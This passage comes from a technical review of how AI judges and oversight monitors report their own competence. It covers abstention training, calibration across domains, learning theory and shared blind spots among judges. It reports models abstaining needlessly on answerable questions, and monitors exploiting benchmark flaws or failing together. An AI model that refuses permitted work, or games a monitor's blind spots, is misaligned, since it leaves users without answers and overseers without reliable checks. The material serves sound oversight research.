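The narrower range keeps the penalty for a confident error from becoming infinite. It also changes what the ratings mean. If a solution has probability $q$ of being correct, the best rating is

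$$v = \frac{10\,(q-0.1)}{0.8}$$

for $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9. A 70% chance should therefore get a rating of 7.5, and anything above 90% should get a 10. An operator who read a 10 as certainty would trust the verifier too much.

Before training, the model gave high ratings to almost everything. Training widened the gap between its ratings of right and wrong solutions and made it much better at noticing when two solutions were both wrong. Training also helped it rate solutions from a larger model. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-32B reached 77% accuracy when a program requested more solutions only if the verifier had rejected the first ones. This used about a quarter fewer tokens than a majority vote. Garg and colleagues describe the ratings as calibrated, but the wider gap is evidence that the model discriminates between right and wrong solutions,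 not that its ratings are calibrated.

The choice of training cases limits what we can learn from the experiment about a judge at the edge of its ability. The mathematics set had 3,634 cases from 628 questions. Garg and colleagues kept only questions with a numerical answer that a program could check reliably, and excluded proofs. Later in training, the ratings began to cluster around 5, which corresponds to a 50% chance and is what a verifier should give when it can't tell. Some outputs also ran past the length limit, so the researchers concluded that the problems were too hard for the space available. They doubled the limit, encouraged more varied outputs and removed the hardest problems. These changes were reasonable for their aim of solving more problems with less computation, but removing the hardest problems also removed many of the cases where an honest 5 would be most useful to an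 overseer's operator.

Another option is to leave the judge unchanged and add a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the judge's internal activity into a probability. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes a probe fitted with the Brier score. The probe works without repeated verdicts, but the operator must have access to the judge's internals. A probe may also miss information that a larger model would find. In the RLCR experiments, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.66 for the second model.

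### Methods tested on question answering

The other main methods come from experiments in which a model answers questions and reports on its own answers. These experiments show that training can change how often a model admits ignorance, and how many answers are lost as a result. They don't establish that a trained judge would recognise its own wrong verdicts, particularly when judging convincing work from another system. Several of the rewards would also have to change before they could teach a judge with only two verdicts to abstain.

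An early approach was to fine-tune a model on a record of its right and wrong answers. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) found that a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the prompting and sampling methods it tested. The model's weights had to be adjusted, since training only a small predictor on top of the unchanged model didn't work well. Many of the trained models could also estimate the uncertainty of other models, so this method is closer to judging another model's work than most later methods are.

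Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used an evolution strategy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to the weights. Each copy answered trivia questions and, in separate conversations, said whether it knew the answers. It earned one point for a right answer and one for a correct claim about whether it knew. The researchers then moved the original weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies and repeated the process.

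For Qwen2.5 3B, this training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from 0.60 to about 0.75. It also raised $d'$ from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT 5.2's 0.94. $d'$ compares how often the model says it knows the answer when it is right with how often it says so when it is wrong, and is 0 when the two rates are equal. The improvement carried over to an unseen prompt that simply allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

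This reward wouldn't teach a judge choosing between two verdicts to abstain. Saying "yes, I know" scores $2p$ points on average, where $p$ is the probability that the judge's answer is right, and saying "no" scores 1. So "no" scores higher only when the answer is more likely wrong than right, but the better of two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

### Choosing how cautious the model should be

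Mohamadi and colleagues trained models with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation, which gives a reward of $1$ for a right answer, $0$ for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. They trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$. On hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% of all responses to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only one percentage point, to 87.6%. At $\lambda = 10$, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63% and the model abstained on the other 34%.

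If the model's underlying skill had not changed, about three quarters of the answers it withheld at $\lambda = 10$ would have been right. The abstentions were still worthwhile on average, because at that penalty the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 91%.

Training can also push a model into abstaining on everything, as happened on logic puzzles at $\lambda = 20$. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a puzzle, all the rewards are equal and it has nothing left to learn from. At $\lambda = 10$, the abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training, and a developer who stopped there would have thought the method had failed. The rate then fell to about 10%, while the model continued to abstain on more than 95% of hard puzzles.

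Training a separate model for every penalty is inconvenient when a judge handles both trivial and dangerous cases. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to follow a target in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are more than 80% confident". Earlier attempts had produced models that ignored the target. The paper traces this failure to a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. The step subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

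Suppose half the attempts at a question are wrong and half are abstentions. With a 50% target, the penalty is 1 and the rewards are −1 and 0. Subtracting their average (−0.5) and dividing by their standard deviation (0.5) gives adjusted rewards of −1 and 1. With a 90% target, the penalty is 9 and the rewards are −9 and 0, but the adjusted rewards are again −1 and 1. The model therefore receives the same signal for both targets. This problem was common because most groups in training had only one or two distinct rewards.

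He and colleagues removed the division. They multiplied all the rewards for a target $t$ by $(1-t)^b$ to stop the very large penalties at high targets from dominating, and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. Because every reward for a given target shrinks by the same factor, the rule for when to answer stays the same.

As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the abstention rate of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, well short of the 90% target. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38 percentage points, almost as much as for a model trained only for correctness. Because a model can miss such a target, an operator should still check its error rate on labeled cases.

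RLCR offers the same flexibility if a program compares the stated probability with the target. On a score that credits right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target, RLCR did better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153) and the direct method did better with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.188 against 0.146). The RLCR model stated only multiples of 10%, so a program couldn't make finer distinctions. A stated probability is useful for oversight because an operator can change the threshold later without asking for a new verdict.

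### Teaching a model to say what is missing

An overseer that lacks the evidence to judge something should say so and name what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do this on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. One of the unanswerable questions was to find the value of $x^2 + y$, with $y$ never defined. On unanswerable questions, the model got 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it got 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for "I don't know".

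| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Named what was missing | Abstained, answerable | Right, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on written examples | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
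| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. Even with the penalty, teaching it to abstain lowered its accuracy on answerable questions. The version that never saw unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about ten points more than Abstain-R1. Putting five examples in the prompt achieved much of the improvement on unanswerable questions without any training, so it is worth trying first.

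This reward teaches a model to report when it lacks evidence but discourages it from reporting when it lacks ability. If a question is answerable but too hard for the model, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. Even a model with no chance of answering correctly should abstain only if it thinks the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. A judge trained this way would learn to guess about difficult proofs, since a proof usually contains everything needed to judge it. To teach the model to report both limits, the reward would have to score a wrong verdict on an answerable case lower than "I lack the skill to judge this".

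### Who supplies the labels?

All these rewards require someone to decide whether the model was right. If that decision is wrong, training teaches the model to predict the mistake. Suppose half of a set of polished proofs are correct, but the graders accept 90% of the set. A judge trained with the Brier score does best by reporting 90% confidence that each proof is correct, because the $p$ in the formula is now the chance that the graders will accept it. The judge would look perfectly calibrated when tested against the same graders. An abstention reward has the same weakness, since a wrong verdict that the graders share still earns a point.

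Developers can get reliable labels for some hard cases by withholding information from the judge. For example, they could use the experts' answers from the finance study by Krumdick and colleagues. The judge would see only the question and the response, and the training program would score its verdict using the expert's answer. Many cases would then be too hard for the judge but still have a known answer. Training on these cases can teach a judge what its failures have in common. For work that the experts can't check either, the developer has to hope that the lesson carries over.

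Evidence limits are easier to create on purpose. Damani and colleagues removed the relevant paragraphs but kept the right answers, so they could use those answers to reward or penalise the model without anyone deciding which questions could no longer be answered. The same approach would work for Xin Xu's data leaks, where the tester knows which replies contain a leak but the monitor can't tell. Abstain-R1 needs more labels, because someone has to mark each question as answerable or not and write down what is missing. The disagreement between Haoran Xu's reviewers shows how unreliable such labels can be when the evidence is messy.

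Another AI judge could replace the labels. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tested this by training question-answering models with small judges that had no reference answers. In one set of runs, a judge applied its usual standard, and "I don't know" earned 0.85 of the credit for an answer the judge accepted. The trained model abstained on 17% of questions and answered 33% wrongly. With a much stricter judge, it abstained on 63% and answered 4% wrongly, but its right answers fell from 50% to 33%. Strictness helps because a lenient judge accepts so many wrong answers that guessing still earns more credit than abstaining. A strict judge still rewards the wrong answers it rates most convincing, and training makes those more common.

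## Do competence reports stay reliable on harder and unfamiliar tasks?

Developers can train and calibrate an overseer only on cases with known answers, but scalable oversight relies on its competence reports for cases where nobody knows the answer, which are usually harder or less familiar. The reports are only partly reliable on these cases. Confidence usually falls as the work gets harder, but by less than accuracy does, and a correction that improves the reports on one kind of work can make them worse on another. A few dozen labeled cases of the new kind restore much of the lost reliability, but nobody can label cases that are beyond every available grader.

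### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Almost all were underconfident on easy science and reading questions, and they tended to be overconfident on hard logic puzzles from a law school admission test. In the task closest to judging, the models estimated the chance that answers supplied by the researchers were right. About half of those answers were hallucinations, and the models' estimates were too high.

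Those question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so the researchers built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, and it must guess the age at which the person will die and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, where the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%. From the 20-year range to the harder one-year range, the real probability fell by 82 percentage points and the stated one by only 46.

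A judge will show this pattern if its confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, for example by changing a quarter as much as its accuracy does.

| Cases | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | −10 |
| Medium | 75% | 80% | +5 |
| Hard | 55% | 75% | +20 |

In general, let $a$ be the accuracy at one level of difficulty, $\bar a$ and $\bar c$ the average accuracy and confidence over all levels, and $k$ the fraction of any change in accuracy that appears in the confidence. Then

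$$c - a = (\bar c - \bar a) + (1-k)(\bar a - a).$$

The first term is the judge's general overconfidence, which is 5 points here. The second grows as the cases get harder, and disappears only if $k$ is 1. Lowering all the judge's numbers by 5 points would make its average confidence exactly right for this mix of cases. But if the next batch contained only hard cases, the judge would state 70% confidence and be right 55% of the time.

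Models that reason before answering did much better on LifeEval. Michael and colleagues measured how steeply overconfidence rose with difficulty; a model that ignored difficulty would have a slope of about 1. The six models without long reasoning averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17. However, LifeEval includes the margin of error in the prompt, so the model can see how hard each question is, which it couldn't do with a proof that contains a subtle mistake. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and found that they could pick out the hardest tasks, but that below that level their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. Adding a red herring hurt their performance most on problems they had rated as easy.

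### Moving a correction from one subject to another

Operators can correct the numbers of an overseer they know is overconfident, and this works well while the cases stay similar. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate statistics, such as how common a disease is, and to give a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The researchers used 30% of the questions in each dataset to work out how much wider the ranges should be. The corrected ranges mostly came close to the 95% target on the remaining questions from the same dataset.

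Afrin and Shihab tested what happens when the new cases come from somewhere else. Thirteen judges stated the probability that a small model's answer was right, in eight subjects that included school mathematics, code, trivia and summaries. The researchers fitted a correction on one subject and applied it to another, in 1,176 combinations. They tried several corrections, two of which work on the log odds of the stated probability $s$:

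$$L = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Temperature scaling divides $L$ by a constant $T$. With $T = 2$, a stated 95% becomes 81%, and 50% stays the same. Platt scaling replaces $L$ with $aL + b$, so it can also raise or lower every probability. The table covers the eight judges in the main experiment. The last column is the share of combinations in which the correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Labels from the new subject | Average change in Brier score | Did harm |
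|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, fitted on one other subject | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, fitted on one other subject | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, fitted on all other subjects | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, fitted on the new subject | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, fitted on the new subject | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |

Before correction, these judges had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Even the best correction brought them only to about 0.24, so most of the gain probably came from making extreme probabilities more moderate, which helps an overconfident judge in any subject. Platt scaling also adjusts to how often the answers in the old subject were right. A fifth of the Platt corrections gave every answer nearly the same probability, and there was no reason to expect that probability to suit the new subject.

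Platt corrections fitted on another subject seemed to do more harm to better judges. Four newer judges started at 0.299 (lower is better), and these corrections made them worse in 55% of combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. A correction from another subject worsened its score to 0.284 on average, while one fitted on 16 labels from the new subject improved it to 0.180 and never did harm. The trend is only suggestive because it rests on one strong judge, with 40 answers per subject.

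Afrin and Shihab also asked whether an operator could predict which corrections would fail. The obvious warning sign, a large gap between the old and new subjects in how often the answers are right, had a correlation of 0.25 with the harm from Platt scaling, with a margin of error that included zero. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. To see why this gap can mislead, suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half 75%, and these figures are accurate in the old subject. They are also accurate in one new subject, but in another they are reversed, so that the answers rated 25% are right 75% of the time. Half of all answers are right in every subject, so the gap is zero both times, but the judge's average error is zero in the first new subject and 50 points in the second.

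The judge's Brier score on 16 labeled cases from the new subject did predict trouble, whichever of the two models wrote the answers. An operator who has those labels can use them to fit a correction directly. The researchers also derived a statistical test that can prove a correction has failed, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the failures.

No method can correct a judge's scores on a new subject without either labels or an assumption about that subject. Suppose the judge gives every new answer the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are right. The operator sees the same data in both cases, so any probability a correction assigns will be wrong by at least 25 points in one of them. A popular assumption is that similar cases behave alike, so a correction can give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. In this experiment, a simple classifier could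 tell the subjects' questions apart almost perfectly. With so little overlap, the weights came out nearly equal and changed nothing.

### Learners that may say "I don't know"

Some learning theory gives guarantees for unfamiliar cases, provided the learner may decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines one such setting, called KWIK learning. Cases arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each case, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", after which it sees the true answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a fixed limit.

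The simplest version has a finite list $H$ of possible rules and no noise. The learner keeps every rule that fits what it has seen. If the remaining rules agree on a new case, it gives their answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", and the true answer then eliminates at least one rule. The correct rule is never eliminated, so the learner says "I don't know" at most $|H| - 1$ times. El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner, described earlier, declines in the same way, but here the limit on "I don't know" answers holds even if the later cases look nothing like the earlier ones.

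Li and colleagues describe a bar where one customer always starts a fight unless a particular peacemaker is there. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who either man is. With 10 customers, there are 90 possible pairings of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 different groups could turn up.

A learner that is allowed a few mistakes can say "I don't know" less often. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm that makes at most $k$ mistakes and says "I don't know" at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ times. If the bar owner can tolerate one mistake, the limit on "I don't know" answers drops from 89 to about 19. Noise makes these answers more frequent. To estimate a single unknown probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the method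 in *Knows What It Knows* needs 185 observations, and says "I don't know" each time. Longer lists of rules can also require too much memory, since storing every remaining rule can take an exponential amount, as *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) points out.

The guarantee also depends on the true rule being on the list. Suppose fights start when two rivals meet, but the list doesn't include that rule. The owner sees each rival come in without the other and no fight follows, which eliminates every rule that names either of them as the cause. When both come in together, all the remaining rules predict a quiet evening. The owner confidently gives the wrong answer, as a panel of judges can when they share a blind spot.

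### Guarantees for arbitrary test cases

A second theory does not need the true answers to new cases. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that has labeled examples from one distribution, $P$, and must classify cases from any other distribution, $Q$. The learner also receives an unlabeled sample from $Q$. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before the COVID-19 pandemic may have to classify scans from patients who have the disease.

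Their algorithm first fits a rule to the labeled examples. It then looks for a rival rule that agrees with the first on those examples but disagrees with it on many of the new, unlabeled cases. The labeled examples don't determine which rule is right, so the learner declines every case on which the two disagree, then searches for another rival. The learner needs the unlabeled cases because an adversary could otherwise find one case that it gets wrong and submit it over and over. It can use them to detect a suspicious cluster of new cases where it has few labeled examples.

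For enough examples, the algorithm guarantees with high probability that

$$\Pr_P(\text{decline}) + \Pr_Q(\text{answer wrongly}) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$. Here $n$ is the number of examples, and $d$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of rules is. The guarantee limits how often the learner declines familiar cases, because no useful limit can hold for arbitrary new ones. The limit for new cases depends on the total variation distance that appeared in Xin Xu's work on monitors:

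$$\Pr_Q(\text{decline}) \le \Pr_P(\text{decline}) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the learner declines 2% of familiar cases and the distance between the familiar and new cases is 0.3, it declines at most 32% of the new ones. If the familiar and new cases don't overlap at all, the distance is 1 and the learner may decline every new case. In an experiment with handwriting, a version of the algorithm that had seen only lower-case letters declined most of the capitals.

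The guaranteed error rate is a share of all new cases, but an operator usually cares about the accepted error rate, which is the share of errors among the cases the learner answers. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and the learner answers only a tenth of the new cases, all the permitted errors could fall in that tenth, making half of its verdicts wrong.

### Which assumptions fail when nobody can grade the work

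KWIK learning describes a judge reasonably well if an expert decides every case the judge declines, since the expert's decision is the true answer that the theory requires. If no expert can decide the case, the judge eliminates no rules and will keep saying "I don't know" to cases of that kind. The theory also assumes that a correct rule is among those the judge starts with, which is doubtful even when experts are available. A language model has no explicit list of rules for judging proofs, and nothing ensures that it could learn a correct one.

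The theory of Goldwasser and colleagues is closer to the overseer's situation, because an operator who needs to judge a thousand new proofs already has the unlabeled cases it requires. The theory also requires the right verdict on each case to be the same in training and in use. This assumption is safe for proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on when someone checks them, but less safe for a standard such as "harmful", which people revise.

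Proofs beyond all human graders may overlap so little with the graded ones that the total variation distance between them is close to 1. A large neural network is flexible enough to fit every labeled proof and still give either verdict on almost any new one, so the algorithm would find a rival rule for nearly every new proof and decline to judge it. That would be safe, but the operator would have no working overseer. Any more useful report depends on how a particular model generalises from easier cases to harder ones, which only experiments can show.

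### Training on easier cases and testing on harder ones

The most direct test in a grading role uses process reward models, which score a solution step by step. Each score is meant to be the probability that the model writing the solution will reach the right answer from that step. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the real probabilities by having the solver finish each partial solution many times. They fine-tuned a reward model's estimates on 500 questions from the MATH benchmark, then tested the model on other MATH problems and on the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The table gives ECE before and after this training. The last column gives the AIME result after training with every confidence bin weighted equally, however few cases it holds.

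| Solver | AIME solved | MATH, before | MATH, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME, after, equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.3% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.9% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
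| R1-Qwen 7B | 14.1% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Before training, the reward model was worse calibrated on AIME than on MATH for five of the six solvers. Training on MATH alone removed most of the calibration error on AIME. Simple rescaling, including temperature scaling, typically failed on AIME because it adjusts a given score the same way on every problem. The trained model could also use the problem itself, and it evidently detected that AIME was harder.

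It is less clear whether the trained reward model could also tell which solutions would succeed. The solvers failed on nearly all AIME problems, so a reward model that always predicted 0% would have an ECE roughly equal to the share solved. The trained model did clearly better than that only for R1-Qwen 7B. The last column shows large errors in the less common confidence bins. An overseer that has learned to doubt every hard case is safer than an overconfident one, but it can't identify which hard cases it could decide.

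Probes on judges' internal activity raise a similar doubt. *Calibrating LLM Judges* trained probes on one large benchmark and tested them on two others. On JudgeBench, which is hard, the six main judges' probes had ECEs between 0.05 and 0.14 and were better calibrated than the judges' stated confidence in every case. On RewardBench, which is easier, the probes were underconfident and did worse than stated confidence in every case. Stated confidence did well there because the judges, which are usually overconfident, were nearly always right. Good calibration on a new benchmark may therefore mean only that the average confidence happens to match its difficulty. The training benchmark included graduate-level science, so this was not a clean test of moving from easy to hard tasks.

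Discrimination doesn't depend on the average in this way. In the comparison described earlier, GPT-6 Astra's confidence was as informative on JudgeBench as on RewardBench, but JEV's was less informative on JudgeBench. In models that answer questions, how well internal signals carry over to new tasks depends on the subject. *No Answer Needed* (2025) describes a probe that predicts from a question alone whether the model will answer correctly. After training on trivia, it carried over to most other datasets but not to school arithmetic. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a probe for a model's assessment of its own answers had an AUROC of 0.93 when trained on a test of logical inference and applied to trivia, but only 0.59 in the opposite direction. An operator couldn't have known in advance which direction would work.

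Thresholds that limit the error rate fail as the earlier example would suggest. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) calibrated such a threshold on one set of questions and applied it to another. When the threshold was calibrated on the easier set and applied to the harder one, two models answered too often, and their error rates were several times the target. In the other direction, the threshold was too cautious. A third model, which was about equally accurate on both sets, stayed close to the target in both directions. Recalibrating on 25 labeled questions from the new set restored the target error rate in every case, but the models answered fewer questions.

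*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that a threshold calibrated on easy questions led the model to decline every hard one. This result seems safer, but the experiment defined hard questions by the same confidence score that the threshold used, so the model was bound to decline them. The dangerous cases for an overseer are hard questions that it mistakes for easy ones, and this design excludes them.

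All the harder tests in these studies have answers that can be checked. The AIME problems in the reward-model experiment, for example, were hard for the solvers, but a program can check the answers. Researchers can measure how a judge's confidence changes from easy to medium to hard cases as long as someone can grade them. Extending that trend to work that no one can grade assumes that nothing new goes wrong there. The example of the two rivals in the bar shows how a learner can be right on every case it has seen and still be wrong on the next.

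## How can a competence report be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

Nobody can directly check an overseer's report about its competence on a case with no known answer. An operator can test the overseer on cases that people have been able to decide, then assume that its reports are just as accurate elsewhere. Comparing several judges or reading a model's internal activity still relies on that assumption, because an operator needs trusted labels to interpret the results. Even without labels, an operator can catch some overconfident judges, because judges that disagree can't all be right.

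### Answers hidden from the judge

The simplest test uses cases that experts have already decided and hides their answers from the judge. The finance questions of Krumdick and colleagues would suit it, since many judges couldn't answer them. If a judge states 90% confidence in each of 200 verdicts and only 120 are right, it overstates its competence on questions of this kind. The test assumes that the judge didn't see the answers in training and that work too hard for the experts to grade resembles the work they can grade.

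Expert labels are expensive, so an operator might have a second AI model, a checker, mark the judge's verdicts instead. These marks can be badly misleading. Suppose a checker would be right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Two judges both get those 80 right, but one gets 5 of the other 20 right and the other gets 15. The checker marks each of these extra right answers as a mistake, so it scores the judge with 95 right answers at 85 and the judge with 85 right answers at 95. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that the ranking always reverses in this situation.

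A few true labels can correct the bias. Let $s$ be 1 if a verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde s$ be the checker's mark for the same verdict. The operator has both for $n$ verdicts and only the checker's mark for $N$ others. The corrected estimate of how often the judge is right is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j).$$

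The first term is the checker's average mark. The second corrects for the checker's error, as measured on the labeled verdicts. The operator can combine this estimate with the plain average of the labels. With the best weighting, the combined estimate is at most as precise as a plain average of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method that treats the checker as a black box can do better with yes-or-no marks. They also proved that $\rho^2$ is at most ½ if the checker's marks are right at least half the time but no more often than the judge's verdicts. In that case, the checker can at most halve the number of labels needed. An operator who would have needed 400 labels still needs at least 200, even if the checker marks a million verdicts.

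To see why, suppose the judge gets 90 of 100 verdicts right and the checker correctly approves or rejects 90 of the 100. At best, the checker rejects all 10 wrong verdicts, and its 10 mistakes are rejections of right ones. Half of its 20 rejections are then mistaken, and only true labels can show which half. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, so each label is worth 1.8. If the checker instead approves 5 wrong verdicts and rejects 5 right ones, each label is worth only about 1.25.

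A similar limit holds for this estimator when the checker gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks. A more accurate checker raises the limit, from two to four if it makes half as many mistakes as the judge. The limit may not hold where checking a piece of work is much easier than doing it. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no marks, the value of a label stayed below two except when strong models marked a much weaker one.

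A checker that abstains can introduce a new bias, as Dorner and colleagues point out. The judge in the earlier example was right on 76 of 80 easy cases and 10 of 20 hard ones, an overall accuracy of 86%. A perfect checker that declined all the hard cases would put the judge's accuracy at 95%.

### Outcomes that arrive later

Some answers become known later. For example, a judge can estimate the chance that a software repair will run for a month without a fault, and the operator can compare its estimates with what happens. These outcomes don't depend on a grader's opinion, so they can expose mistakes that judges and experts share. But the check works only if the outcome measures what the operator cares about. Code with a backdoor that nobody uses in the first month leaves the same record as safe code. Outcomes can also be noisy, as they were in many of the customer tests in Dooskin's study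 of web pages.

Rejected work is harder to check than approved work. Suppose a judge approves 60 of 100 repairs and 54 of those work. Nobody runs the other 40, so the judge may have rejected 5 good repairs or 35. An operator could estimate the number by running a random sample of the rejected repairs in a sealed test environment. Some results take so long that the developer may have replaced the judge before they come in.

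### Planted cases that no one can decide

An operator can test whether an overseer admits that evidence is missing by building cases that provably lack it. In Xin Xu's test of data leaks, each field, such as a delivery address, has a pool of four interchangeable values. A program draws two of them at random, then randomly picks which one belongs to the customer. The monitor sees only the value in the assistant's reply, which is equally likely to be the customer's or somebody else's. A monitor that claims to know whose value it is must therefore be wrong about its competence, even if its verdict happens to be right.

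The same construction can supply the right probability for cases that are partly decidable. Suppose leaks and clean replies are equally common, and a share $\lambda$ of the leaks contain an obviously wrong kind of value, like the blood type in the earlier example. For any other reply,

$$P(\text{clean}) = \frac{1}{2-\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a monitor that knows these proportions should approve such a reply with 67% confidence. Expert labels can only show whether confidence is right on average over many cases, but here the operator knows the right confidence for each case. A good test would also include decidable cases, because otherwise a monitor could pass by always abstaining.

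The proof is necessary because an earlier version of the benchmark was flawed, and AI judges missed the flaw. Xu had written one pair of values by hand for each of 40 domains, or kinds of personal data. Two frontier models checked whether a single exchange really left each case undecidable, and both certified all 40 domains without raising concerns. Xu then compared the two values in the 28 pairs where one was clearly larger, later or of a higher tier. In 25 of them, that value belonged to the other customer. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about 27 times in a million.

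A monitor could therefore have beaten chance by blocking large values, without knowing anything about the customer. Three of Xu's findings did not hold on the repaired benchmark. One model that had seemed stuck at 50% under every procedure reached 79%. The apparent finding that reasoning made oversight worse was reversed. Monitors with access to the customer's true record had seemed to score 90%, but scored 68.2% once they could no longer use the size of the value as a clue.

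Planted cases of this kind test only whether an overseer recognises missing evidence, not whether it knows that a proof is too hard for it. They are also a valid test only if the overseer treats an artificial case as it would treat a real one.

### What agreement between judges proves

The two models that certified Xu's benchmark agreed on every case, but their agreement was weak evidence because both had missed the same flaw. Suppose there are two panels, and every judge on them is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases. On the first panel, the judges make mistakes independently. On the second, 10% of cases contain a trap that fools every judge, and in the remaining cases each judge is independently wrong one time in nine.

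| Panel | Majority right, independent | Majority right, shared trap | Unanimous verdicts right, independent | Unanimous verdicts right, shared trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 judges | 89.6% | 86.9% | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| 9 judges | 98.0% | 89.9% | over 99.99% | 75.7% |

When all the judges fall for the same trap, adding judges brings the majority's accuracy close to 90% but never past it. Unanimity also becomes weaker evidence that the verdict is correct as the panel grows. With nine judges, at least one usually gets an ordinary case wrong, so the panel is rarely unanimous when it is right, but all nine still agree on the wrong answer when they meet the trap.

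*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar gap with nine models from seven families. The models labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models gave the same label in 319 cases and were right in 290 of them, or 90.9%. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

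A common way to express the loss is the effective number of votes. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Kohli's judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Some of this correlation may come from the labels, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. If the majority view is doubtful, all nine judges can have good reason to disagree with it and still be marked wrong.
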